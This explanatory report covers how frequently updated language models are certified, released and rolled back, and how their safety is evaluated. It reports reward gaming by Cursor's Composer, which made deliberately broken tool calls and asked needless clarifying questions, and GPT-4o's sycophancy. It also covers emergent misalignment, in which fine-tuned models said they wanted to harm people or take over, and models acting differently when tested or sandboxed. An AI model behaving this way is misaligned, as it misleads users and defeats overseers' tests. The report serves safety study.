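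To certify a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ when the models disagree on a share $\rho$ of inputs, the number of judgements needed grows roughly as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ for an operator who ignores the disagreements. At 10% disagreement, the difference is a factor of 10. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the harmless updates passed with no judgements. The rest had too much disagreement for that and needed a median of 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when judging inputs at random. DISCERN flagged 98.6% of the updates that lost at least 2 points of accuracy and none of the harmless ones.

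These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because most of the updates were small changes to simple classifiers, and many changed almost no answers. The language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and did only classification, and they disagreed on up to 31% of inputs. Usama and Qadir's ordinary medical update to Qwen changed about 12% of all decisions. If the trend that Balachandran fitted extends that far, certifying such an update would take about 2,400 judgements.

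The guarantee holds only if the choice of which answers to judge doesn't depend on how they turned out, so adding answers that users complained about breaks it. The guarantee also weakens when traffic shifts during the test. With sudden simulated shifts, the 95% limits missed the true value in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced such misses to 6.5%.

Zhang and colleagues test each subgroup separately and keep the deployed model unless every subgroup passes. They mainly argue that failing to find harm is weak evidence of safety. In the example of 1,000 prompts, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, but the data are compatible with a true fall of 1 point. An operator who tolerates a fall of only half a point should therefore not release the candidate yet, even though no test has detected harm.

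The difference matters most with many subgroups and little data. In one simulation, a candidate was slightly worse than permitted on one of 32 subgroups, each with 512 examples. A rule that released the candidate unless a test detected harm did so in 99.7% of trials, partly because correcting for 32 tests made harm even harder to detect. A rule that required positive evidence that each subgroup was within its limit released it in only 2.6% of trials. The second rule needs no correction for the number of subgroups, because a harmful candidate has to pass the test on the subgroup it harms.

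But good candidates often fail as well. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, with 35–37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Every run kept the incumbent, even when further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. With 36 examples, their formula subtracts 41 points from the measured difference to allow for chance, so a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by 38 points, which no realistic candidate could have done. The formula is cautious and ignores how often the two models agree, and a sharper test would need fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues haven't tried the method on large language models.

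Tolerated losses also add up across releases. An operator who accepts a loss of up to half a point at each release, and releases 34 times a week, could lose 17 points in a week without breaking the rule. Balachandran suggests dividing the permitted error among releases so that false verdicts stay rare however many releases there are. This doesn't prevent a long series of small losses, each within the tolerance, from correctly passing. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every candidate with a fixed reference or limiting the total loss.

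The three tests answer different questions, and an operator with enough data could use all of them.

| Test | What it certifies | Answers people must judge | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped certificate (Usama and Qadir) | Few decisions changed outside the declared scope | None | Harmful changes inside the scope |
| DISCERN (Balachandran) | Average accuracy fell by less than the tolerance | A sample of the disagreements | Many flips that cancel out |
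| Subgroup test (Zhang and colleagues) | No listed subgroup fell by more than its tolerance | All test examples, unless scoring is automatic | Flips that cancel out within a subgroup, and harm to unlisted groups |

### Rare failures and open-ended chat

All three certificates are about averages, so they allow some serious failures. If a service makes a million decisions a day outside an update's scope, a leakage limit of 2% permits 20,000 of them to change. If a single wrong answer would be dangerous, the operator needs targeted tests for that failure, however good the average is.

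None of the tests can certify that an update left open-ended chat unchanged. In Usama and Qadir's chat test, no update passed at 5% or even 10%, and neither did the unchanged model. Balachandran's theory excludes replies that someone has to judge. Zhang and colleagues' test could in principle use a judge model's scores between 0 and 1, but it would then certify only that the average score hadn't fallen, and two replies that recommend different medicines can get the same score.

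For chat, an operator can extract a decision from each reply, such as which medicine it recommends or whether it tells the user to see a doctor, and test those decisions instead. These tests cover only the decisions the operator thought to extract. Another idea, which Usama and Qadir leave open, is to certify how much more an update changes replies than a tiny random change to the weights does. In their results, the anchored policy updates changed about as many replies as the random change did, while the ordinary ones changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as many.

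## Releasing and undoing updates within hours

An operator who releases updates every few hours has to collect data, train the candidate, test it and load it onto the servers in that time. Cursor has described how it fits these steps into about five hours for its coding agent, Composer.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle with five steps.

1. **Collect.** Cursor's editor records how users respond to the checkpoint in service. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens from these interactions.
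2. **Score.** Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
3. **Train.** Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
4. **Check.** Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites and looks for significant regressions.
5. **Release.** If the results are good, the checkpoint goes to users.

The cycle can be this short because users now usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often as agents work alone for hours, but to assess a finished piece of work each time. In August 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still described several releases a day.

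Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that its main reinforcement learning run also trained all of them. So Cursor can't rely on an adapter or a few table rows to keep an update small or easy to remove.

Cursor checks its models with several test suites. One, CursorBench, uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. These tasks typically involve changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7–10 in two public benchmarks. Other suites test how the model handles vague requests, instructions and interruptions, and whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. Cursor doesn't disclose which suites it runs on every checkpoint, how large a regression blocks a release or how it withdraws a bad checkpoint.

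In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor. This helps because if an update makes Composer worse at medical questions, Cursor can probably ignore the regression, but the operator of a general chatbot can't.

Cursor also reports a randomised comparison for Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give margins of error, the number of users or the number of updates they cover, so readers can't tell how much a single five-hour update achieves.

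The company's earlier figures for its Tab model show why it helps to look at several measures together. Jain reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer that they didn't want.

### Two rewards that failed

Live training can go wrong when the reward doesn't match what users need. Jackson and colleagues give two examples.

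Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds on 20% of tasks of a certain kind. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes valid attempts less likely and can make broken calls more likely, since they aren't penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, a valid attempt earns more on average than a broken call.

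In the other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply that only asked a question couldn't lose points for bad code, and the reward never penalised asking too many questions. Cursor saw that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward function to stabilise that share, but it hasn't published the new formula.

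Tab's reward deliberately has the same feature, since showing no suggestion earns zero. This works for Tab because an unwanted suggestion distracts a programmer who is typing. But a Composer user has asked for something, so a needless question delays the work.

A check that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline like this. If the share of replies with edits fell by 0.5% of its value at every release, no single drop would look alarming, but after a week of 34 releases the share would be down by 16%.

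Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is convincing for failures that annoy people immediately, but much less so for failures that people enjoy, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the operator shows the candidate to more users only after it has passed a safer test. Zhang and colleagues' survey recommends such a sequence, with entry thresholds, gradual rollout, monitoring and reversible rollback. To see what fits into five hours, suppose a service handles a million requests a day, or about 42,000 an hour.

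The operator can begin by running the candidate in shadow, which means sending it copies of live requests while users see only the current model's answers. This reveals crashes, slow replies and changed decisions, and it is enough to run Usama and Qadir's leakage test.

Shadowing can't show how users would react to the candidate's answers or where its conversations would lead, because the incumbent wrote all the earlier replies. Shadowing an agent also requires the operator to simulate the candidate's tools, because otherwise both models could send the same email to a customer.

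OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method does something similar with stored conversations. It removes the old model's reply from recent conversations, has the candidate model write a new one and searches the new replies for unfamiliar failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses the rate of each failure as a forecast, which OpenAI can check against real traffic after release.

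Rare failures are still hard to detect. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The example service takes almost five hours to receive that many. At that rate, the operator would need about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Detecting a doubling of the rate, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, would take about 4.7 million messages from each version.

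After shadowing, the operator can give the candidate a small share of real traffic, often called a canary release. This mainly limits the damage from obvious faults. With 1% of traffic for an hour, the candidate answers about 420 requests, which gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.7% of requests. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 will probably be missed.

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, then randomly assigns users to the incumbent or the candidate and compares the two groups. It is the only stage before full release that can reliably measure how the candidate changes users' behaviour. If 20% of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, detecting a relative fall of 3.13%, the size Cursor reported, would take about 63,000 requests per group, or three hours of the service's entire traffic. The true number would be higher, because requests from the same user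 aren't independent. Users in some time zones would also be asleep for the whole test.

Cursor doesn't say whether each five-hour checkpoint goes through such a comparison. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's approach for code completion, which releases a new model only if users accept its suggestions more often than the old model's.

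Some harms take longer to appear than any of these stages lasts. A user may slowly come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, or suggested code may fail months later under heavy load. Even Cursor's measure of whether edits stay in the code can cover only the first few hours after an edit if it is to influence the next checkpoint.

As a compromise, the operator could serve each new checkpoint to volunteers and collect training data from them, but move everyone else to a new version only once a week. But live training needs a lot of data, and a small group of volunteers may not provide enough. Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress.

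### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that passed most of these stages but had to be withdrawn. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

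Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

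OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that free users were back on the old version and paying users would follow.

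OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The later spread of goblin mentions through its models suggests that habits nobody measures can still reach release.

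About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback, enough time for 24 updates at one every five hours. An operator releasing that often would also have little time for the hands-on testing that came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI needed a measurement of sycophancy itself, which it lacked. A longer A/B test might not have helped, because users' approval was part of what had misled the company.

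### Undoing an update, component by component

Changing the system prompt, as OpenAI did first, is usually the fastest way to reduce harm, but it leaves the faulty weights in place. To remove the update, the operator needs saved copies of whatever the update changed.

| Component | How to undo the update | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Detach it, or attach its previous version | Whether later adapters learned to work alongside it |
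| Merged adapter or edited matrix | Load the saved matrix | Whether later updates changed the same matrix |
| Embedding or memory rows | Write the saved rows back | Whether later updates changed the same rows, and whether any keys changed |
| Gate in front of an updated component | Make it reject every input | Whether the incumbent is still loaded on the servers |
| Router inside a mixture of experts | Load the saved router and the experts that match it | Whether training has changed the experts or earlier layers since |
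| All the weights | Load the previous checkpoint, or reverse a stored difference | Whether the rebuilt weights match the old ones exactly |

The last row applies to Cursor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how updated weights went to Cursor's inference servers after every step of the main training run. Cursor sent only the difference from the previous weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes, while a full copy would take about 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter. The servers rebuilt the full model from the chain of differences.

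An operator could keep such a chain for rollback. If each release needed 5 GB, a week of 34 releases would take 170 GB, compared with about 70 TB for full copies. The differences have to record exact values to avoid rounding errors. One damaged link can make every later checkpoint impossible to rebuild, so the operator should save a full copy periodically. Cursor hasn't said whether it uses its chain to withdraw releases.

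Servers store intermediate results from the earlier text of an open conversation so that they don't have to reprocess all of it for every new token. After a rollback, those results still come from the withdrawn weights. The operator can delete them and recompute them from the text, or let open conversations finish on the faulty version. Cursor's training servers can switch weights in the middle of an answer, which saves time in training. In a product, this would leave some answers generated partly by one version and partly by another.

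Restoring the weights doesn't undo what the model has already done. Users keep the code it wrote, and its answers may already be in the next training set. Operators can exclude the faulty version's examples from that set if they label every example with the version that produced it, as Cursor does for some of its stored training data. Before live training can properly resume, it needs fresh data from the restored model. It also needs the optimiser's saved state, because Cursor's optimiser, Adam, uses running averages of past gradients.

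### Removing an update from the middle of a sequence

Suppose an operator releases update 10 and then finds that update 4 is harmful. Restoring the checkpoint from before update 4 is safe but discards the next six updates. Subtracting only update 4 keeps those later updates, but they were trained on a model that included it.

Removing an update can disrupt a later one that depends on it. For example, a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1, and its output is $abx$. One update raises $a$ to 2, and a later update raises $b$ to 3 to bring the output to $6x$. If the operator then removes the first update by setting $a$ back to 1, the output falls to $3x$, half the later update's target. Without the first update, the later one would have had to raise $b$ to 6.

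An operator can remove the effects of update 4 by retraining updates 5 to 10 without it, except in live reinforcement learning, where the training data are users' reactions to models that contained update 4. The operator can instead train a new update to counteract update 4, but this adds another change that needs testing and may only hide the problem.

An operator can most easily prepare to remove an update before releasing it. The operator could train each small update as a separate adapter on the same frozen base and merge it only after, say, two weeks without complaints. Detaching one adapter would leave the others as they were trained, but the operator would still have to test the remaining combination for interference. This approach suits occasional corrections better than a loop like Cursor's, where each training step starts from the last.

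### Transplanting layers from an older model

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to recover a lost ability without undoing the whole update. They run the better and the worse model on the same task and measure the average size of each matrix's output. They then pick the $K$ matrices where these averages differ most and copy them from the better model into the worse one. This takes no further training, but the two models' matrices must have the same shapes.

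They tested this on 50 maths questions with two pairs of small models, one of which was Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives the three settings in which they copied matrices from the older Phi model into the newer one, the direction a rollback would need.

| Longest answer allowed | Newer model | Older model | Newer model after the transplant | Matrices copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
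| 64 tokens | 16% | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| 128 tokens | 16% | 30% | 26% | 64 |
| 256 tokens | 34% | 34% | 36% | 8 |

This is weak evidence that a transplant can restore an ability. Each question is worth 2 points, so the gains are two, five and one questions. Yoon and colleagues tried five values of $K$ and reported the best one on the same 50 questions, which favours lucky results. When they allowed 512 tokens, the newer model scored 40% and the older one 36%. The newer model may have been no worse at maths but needed more tokens to reach its answer, and the transplant may have shortened its responses.

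The largest gain also required copying half of the 128 candidate matrices. Yoon and colleagues say the model keeps most of its other abilities, but they tested only maths. In the other pair, a transplant from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B into its base version raised the score from 6% to 14% with 512 tokens, compared with 30% for the chat version.

An operator who still has the older model can use a router to send maths questions to it. That takes more memory, but it restores the old behaviour exactly on the questions the router redirects. A transplant creates a new model that needs all the usual tests, so for now it is a poor choice for an emergency.

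### What speed does to the guarantees

Frequent releases quickly use up any allowance for leakage. If each update may cause up to 5% drift and one is released every five hours, the total drift allowed reaches 100% after 20 updates, or 100 hours.

Stricter tests don't solve this. An operator that releases every five hours makes about 144 releases a month, so to keep the summed limit below 10%, each update could change at most 0.07% of decisions. This is at most a tenth of the self-disagreement floor for letter choices, so no test of raw decisions could confirm a change that small. An operator releasing this often needs to remove the numerical noise or compare each candidate directly with a fixed earlier model. Releasing less often also helps, because at one release a week the 5% tolerance would take 20 weeks to add up to 100%.

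Updates for individual users multiply the versions the operator has to track. Suppose 10,000 users each have an adapter that the operator refreshes daily, on a base model that changes every five hours. In a week, each user gets 34 new bases and 7 new adapters, or 41 new combinations, for a total of 410,000 across all users. The operator can't run an A/B test on a version that only one person uses, and undoing a bad base update also changes the base model under every adapter.

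Keeping the base fixed for a month would reduce the total to 70,000 in most weeks. Version logs matter even more here, since a complaint that names only the product would leave thousands of possible versions.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If 500 organisations each had their own five-hour loop, Cursor would produce about 17,000 checkpoints a week. At 5 GB each, the differences between checkpoints would take up about 85 TB. Each organisation would also supply much less feedback than all of Cursor's users together, so its updates would have to be slower or noisier.

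## Safety evaluation of a model that keeps changing

Leakage and regression tests count changed and wrong answers. A model can pass them and still become more willing to help with a crime, or start giving ordinary users dangerous advice, if few of the test questions touch on either. Training unrelated to safety can cause either problem.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when the people doing it meant no harm. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this can happen with little training data and with harmless data, and using a low-rank adapter doesn't prevent it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a later measurement in which harmless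 fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models without a mixture of experts.

Usama and Qadir tested their medical update on 720 unsafe prompts and found only a small effect. The update changed 1.4–2.1% of the models' decisions to refuse or comply, which is about 10 to 15 prompts. Repeated runs of the unchanged models gave different decisions on 0.3–1.0%, or about 2 to 7 prompts. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show that the models refused less. Anchoring made no measurable difference, perhaps because the anchor prompts were multiple-choice questions.

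### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but in 6% of answers to the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

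*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the code's context in the training data seems to matter.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from that of fine-tuning in general. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code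 wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, scoring 2.38 points lower than its secure-code copy. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did in one. Larger models were generally affected more.

However, small models can also show the effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, though this may be partly because their test included questions about harm and safety. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, and Paulo and colleagues saw a high rate of misalignment in a model a tenth that size. The table's measures differ, so the effect sizes are only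 roughly comparable.

| Training data | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 6% misaligned answers on questions fixed in advance | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code | 12 open models | Consistent misalignment in 2 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Reckless medical advice | 12 open models | Misalignment in all 12 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Risky financial advice | Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |
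| Bad career advice | OLMo 3 7B | About 45% misaligned answers | Paulo and colleagues |
| Correct answers to medical exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions changed | Usama and Qadir |

### Whether stopping early helps

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved a checkpoint every few steps and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse aligned than a copy of the model trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Open models became misaligned in seven of the runs on code, and five of those seven had such a checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned.

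Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o couldn't save checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Early stopping is useful for an operator who already saves checkpoints, but it has two weaknesses. A checkpoint that shows no significant misalignment may still have some that the test was too small to detect. Early stopping also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through training and was present in every checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow task. They found that no strong run stayed better aligned than others that fitted the training data equally well.

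An operator also can't rely on a single safety score. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both lower truthfulness on a standard test and misalignment on the sentence openings. The other 10 showed just one of these problems.

### Competing explanations

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes three explanations for why narrow training spreads so far:

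- Fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains.
- The model learns the intent that the data imply. Someone who hides security holes in code probably means harm, but a teacher who shows them to students doesn't.
- The training process itself favours broad solutions over narrow ones.

The control with educational code fits the second explanation well, but it doesn't rule out the others, because data that imply bad intent might also strengthen a bad persona.

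In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of the persona explanation. They tested whether misalignment depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The pattern did not appear when they gave a model an evil persona through its prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

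The correlation of −0.73 makes individual answers look more predictable than they are, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer that gave the best result for each model. It also seems to conflict with Usama and Qadir's finding that similarity to the training data barely predicted which decisions an update would change. The two results are compatible if similarity predicts where a harmful tendency spreads, while most changed answers to multiple-choice questions are near-ties that almost any disturbance would flip.

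Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content, it caused much less misalignment. Across their models and datasets, changing the format reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%. They also extracted the direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned, so a repair that works after one update can make misalignment worse after another.

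*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training on good examples quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. An operator repairing a misaligned model with a few good examples should therefore test the repair carefully.

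### Why one medical update did so little harm

The small effect on refusals that Usama and Qadir found doesn't contradict these results, because their experiment differed in three ways. Their training data contained correct answers, which implied no bad intent. The model only had to choose a letter, not give open-ended advice. The update was also mild, raising medical accuracy by a few points.

A refusal test measures whether the model still turns down dangerous requests. Emergent misalignment mostly involves harmful answers to innocent questions, where refusing isn't the right response. A model could therefore pass a refusal test perfectly and still advise a user with chest pain to go for a run.

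An operator therefore needs to run both kinds of test on each update, plus a few prompts close to the update's subject. For a medical update, these might be ordinary questions from worried patients. A clean result for one medical update is weak evidence about the next, particularly if that one uses free-form advice or user feedback.

### The argument that evaluations expire

The evidence above comes from models that someone trained once and then tested. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that safety evaluations lose their value when a model keeps learning while people use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar argument about systems that adapt by any means, including stored notes. The case for models whose weights change has five premises:

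1. An evaluation describes the weights that evaluators tested.
2. A model that learns in use soon has different weights.
3. Safety behaviour depends on the same weights that learning changes.
4. Ordinary use can push those weights in a harmful direction.
5. Nobody can repeat the full evaluation after every change.

The first premise is true, but a test of one set of weights is still evidence about a very similar set. The Initiative suggests drift bounds, which limit the measured distance between a deployed model and the evaluated one and trigger a new evaluation if the model moves too far. The bound has to cover unsafe prompts separately, because an average over all traffic could hide a large change in how the model handles them. If unsafe requests make up 0.5% of traffic, an update could reverse every refusal and change only 0.5% of all decisions, well within a 2% limit.

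The second premise doesn't hold for most current products. The Initiative accepts that evaluators can test each update if a developer releases them separately. This is harder when Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours. If an outside evaluation takes two weeks, Cursor could release 67 newer checkpoints before it ends.

The Initiative justifies the third premise by saying that no barrier separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". One answer is to build such a barrier by keeping safety behaviour in components that never learn. The simplest example is a frozen filter that checks the model's outputs. The filter will treat the same text the same way next month, whatever the model has learned.

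Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that developers tune such monitors on the released model. Once the model changes, a monitor may miss new kinds of failure or raise alarms about things the model has learned to handle well. Freezing some of the model's layers gives even less protection, because earlier layers can still change the inputs those layers receive. A frozen filter is still worth having for harms that are easy to recognise from the text alone.

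The Initiative imagines, for the fourth premise, a coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users, most of them with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses a request, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise test-like prompts and respond to them more cautiously.

The story about refusals is plausible because user satisfaction is a poor training signal here. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a good reason and 5 want to do harm. All 100 are pleased if the model gives in and annoyed if it refuses again, so training on their satisfaction can't teach the model to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o shows that user approval can reward bad behaviour. But the Initiative's scenarios are hypothetical, and Pacchiardi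 and colleagues support their version mainly with cases of one-off training, such as emergent misalignment and the goblin habit.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the type of test. An operator can run 720 unsafe prompts on every checkpoint, but cannot repeat a study in which biologists spend weeks probing the model for help with weapons. An operator could reasonably run automated tests on every release and expert tests every few months, or sooner if the automated results change. The Initiative also warns that a model may learn from being tested. An operator can exclude its own test conversations from the training data, but may not recognise those of outside evaluators.

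The argument is strongest when each user's copy learns separately, because frequent retesting works much less well in that case. For a central model updated in separate releases, the argument mainly supports slower releases and better automated tests.

### Exposing a model to many histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes instead of testing it only once. Evaluators would put copies of it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where each copy goes through a different simulated history:

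1. The evaluators write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next.
2. The system learns from these sessions in the same way as it would in use.
3. At intervals, the evaluators pause its learning and run capability and safety tests.
4. They then compare the copies to see which histories led to bad behaviour, and how often.

One of the simulated users can be an attacker. The evaluators would then measure how many sessions the attacker needs to teach a well-behaved copy of the model bad habits, and whether those habits last after the attacker leaves.

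This would be expensive because the evaluators would have to score 1.44 million answers (200 histories, 10 pauses in each and 720 prompts at each pause), not counting the simulated conversations. Even if none of the 200 copies goes wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). In a service with 10,000 users who resemble the simulated ones, up to 150 people would have a badly behaved model.

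Realistic test conditions are also hard to create. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay by researchers at the AI safety group Aether, cites an argument that evaluators may be able to create artificial memories as large as real ones, but not the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work. A system might also detect that it is in a sandbox and behave differently.

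### Forecasting where behaviour will go

The sandbox records can also be used to train a monitor that forecasts the system's behaviour. Each training example contains the system's state, the interactions that followed and the test results after them. The monitor takes the current state and some upcoming inputs and estimates, for example, the chance that the system will stop refusing some dangerous request within the next 20 sessions. The operator could then pause learning before this happens.

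Some early evidence suggests that such forecasts can work. Li, Dai and colleagues predicted where harmful training would spread from the original model's activations alone, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that activations from before training could predict alignment scores afterwards. In pilot runs, Usama and Qadir predicted which decisions an update would change. Each forecast covered one training run on known data, which is much easier than predicting what a model will learn over months of conversations that haven't happened yet.

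Pacchiardi and colleagues name two fundamental obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference $\delta_0$ between two copies grows at rate $\gamma$ per session, it reaches a size $\varepsilon$ that matters after

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_0}$$

sessions. Suppose the difference doubles every session and starts at a thousandth of $\varepsilon$. The forecast then fails after about 10 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend it by only another 10.

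The other obstacle is that learning may settle into several different patterns, called attractors, depending on where it starts. For example, a note that a user likes blunt answers may lead the model to give blunter answers, and the user's praise for them then strengthens the note. Even if every history tested in the sandbox settles into a harmless pattern, a rare untested history may still lead to a harmful one, so these tests can find harmful patterns but can't rule them out.

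Nobody knows how serious either obstacle is for language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring both in today's systems and designing future systems to be easier to predict. One suggestion is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience. Suppose each session keeps 90% of the old state and adds something new. After 22 identical sessions, only about a tenth of any initial difference between the copies remains. But under this simple rule, whatever the system learned 22 sessions ago has faded by just as much, so making the system more predictable also makes it forget faster.

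Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much a system can learn before someone checks it, and adding circuit breakers that stop or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. These measures are easier to adopt because an operator can add them without a new learning method. All of the proposed measures are voluntary, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer under commercial pressure may skip them.

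### Monitoring the inside of the model

The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually make monitoring take less work. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, an operator could check those after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. Such a check might also reveal damage before behaviour changes. As the Initiative says, the tools for this don't exist yet, since current methods mostly describe a model that doesn't change.

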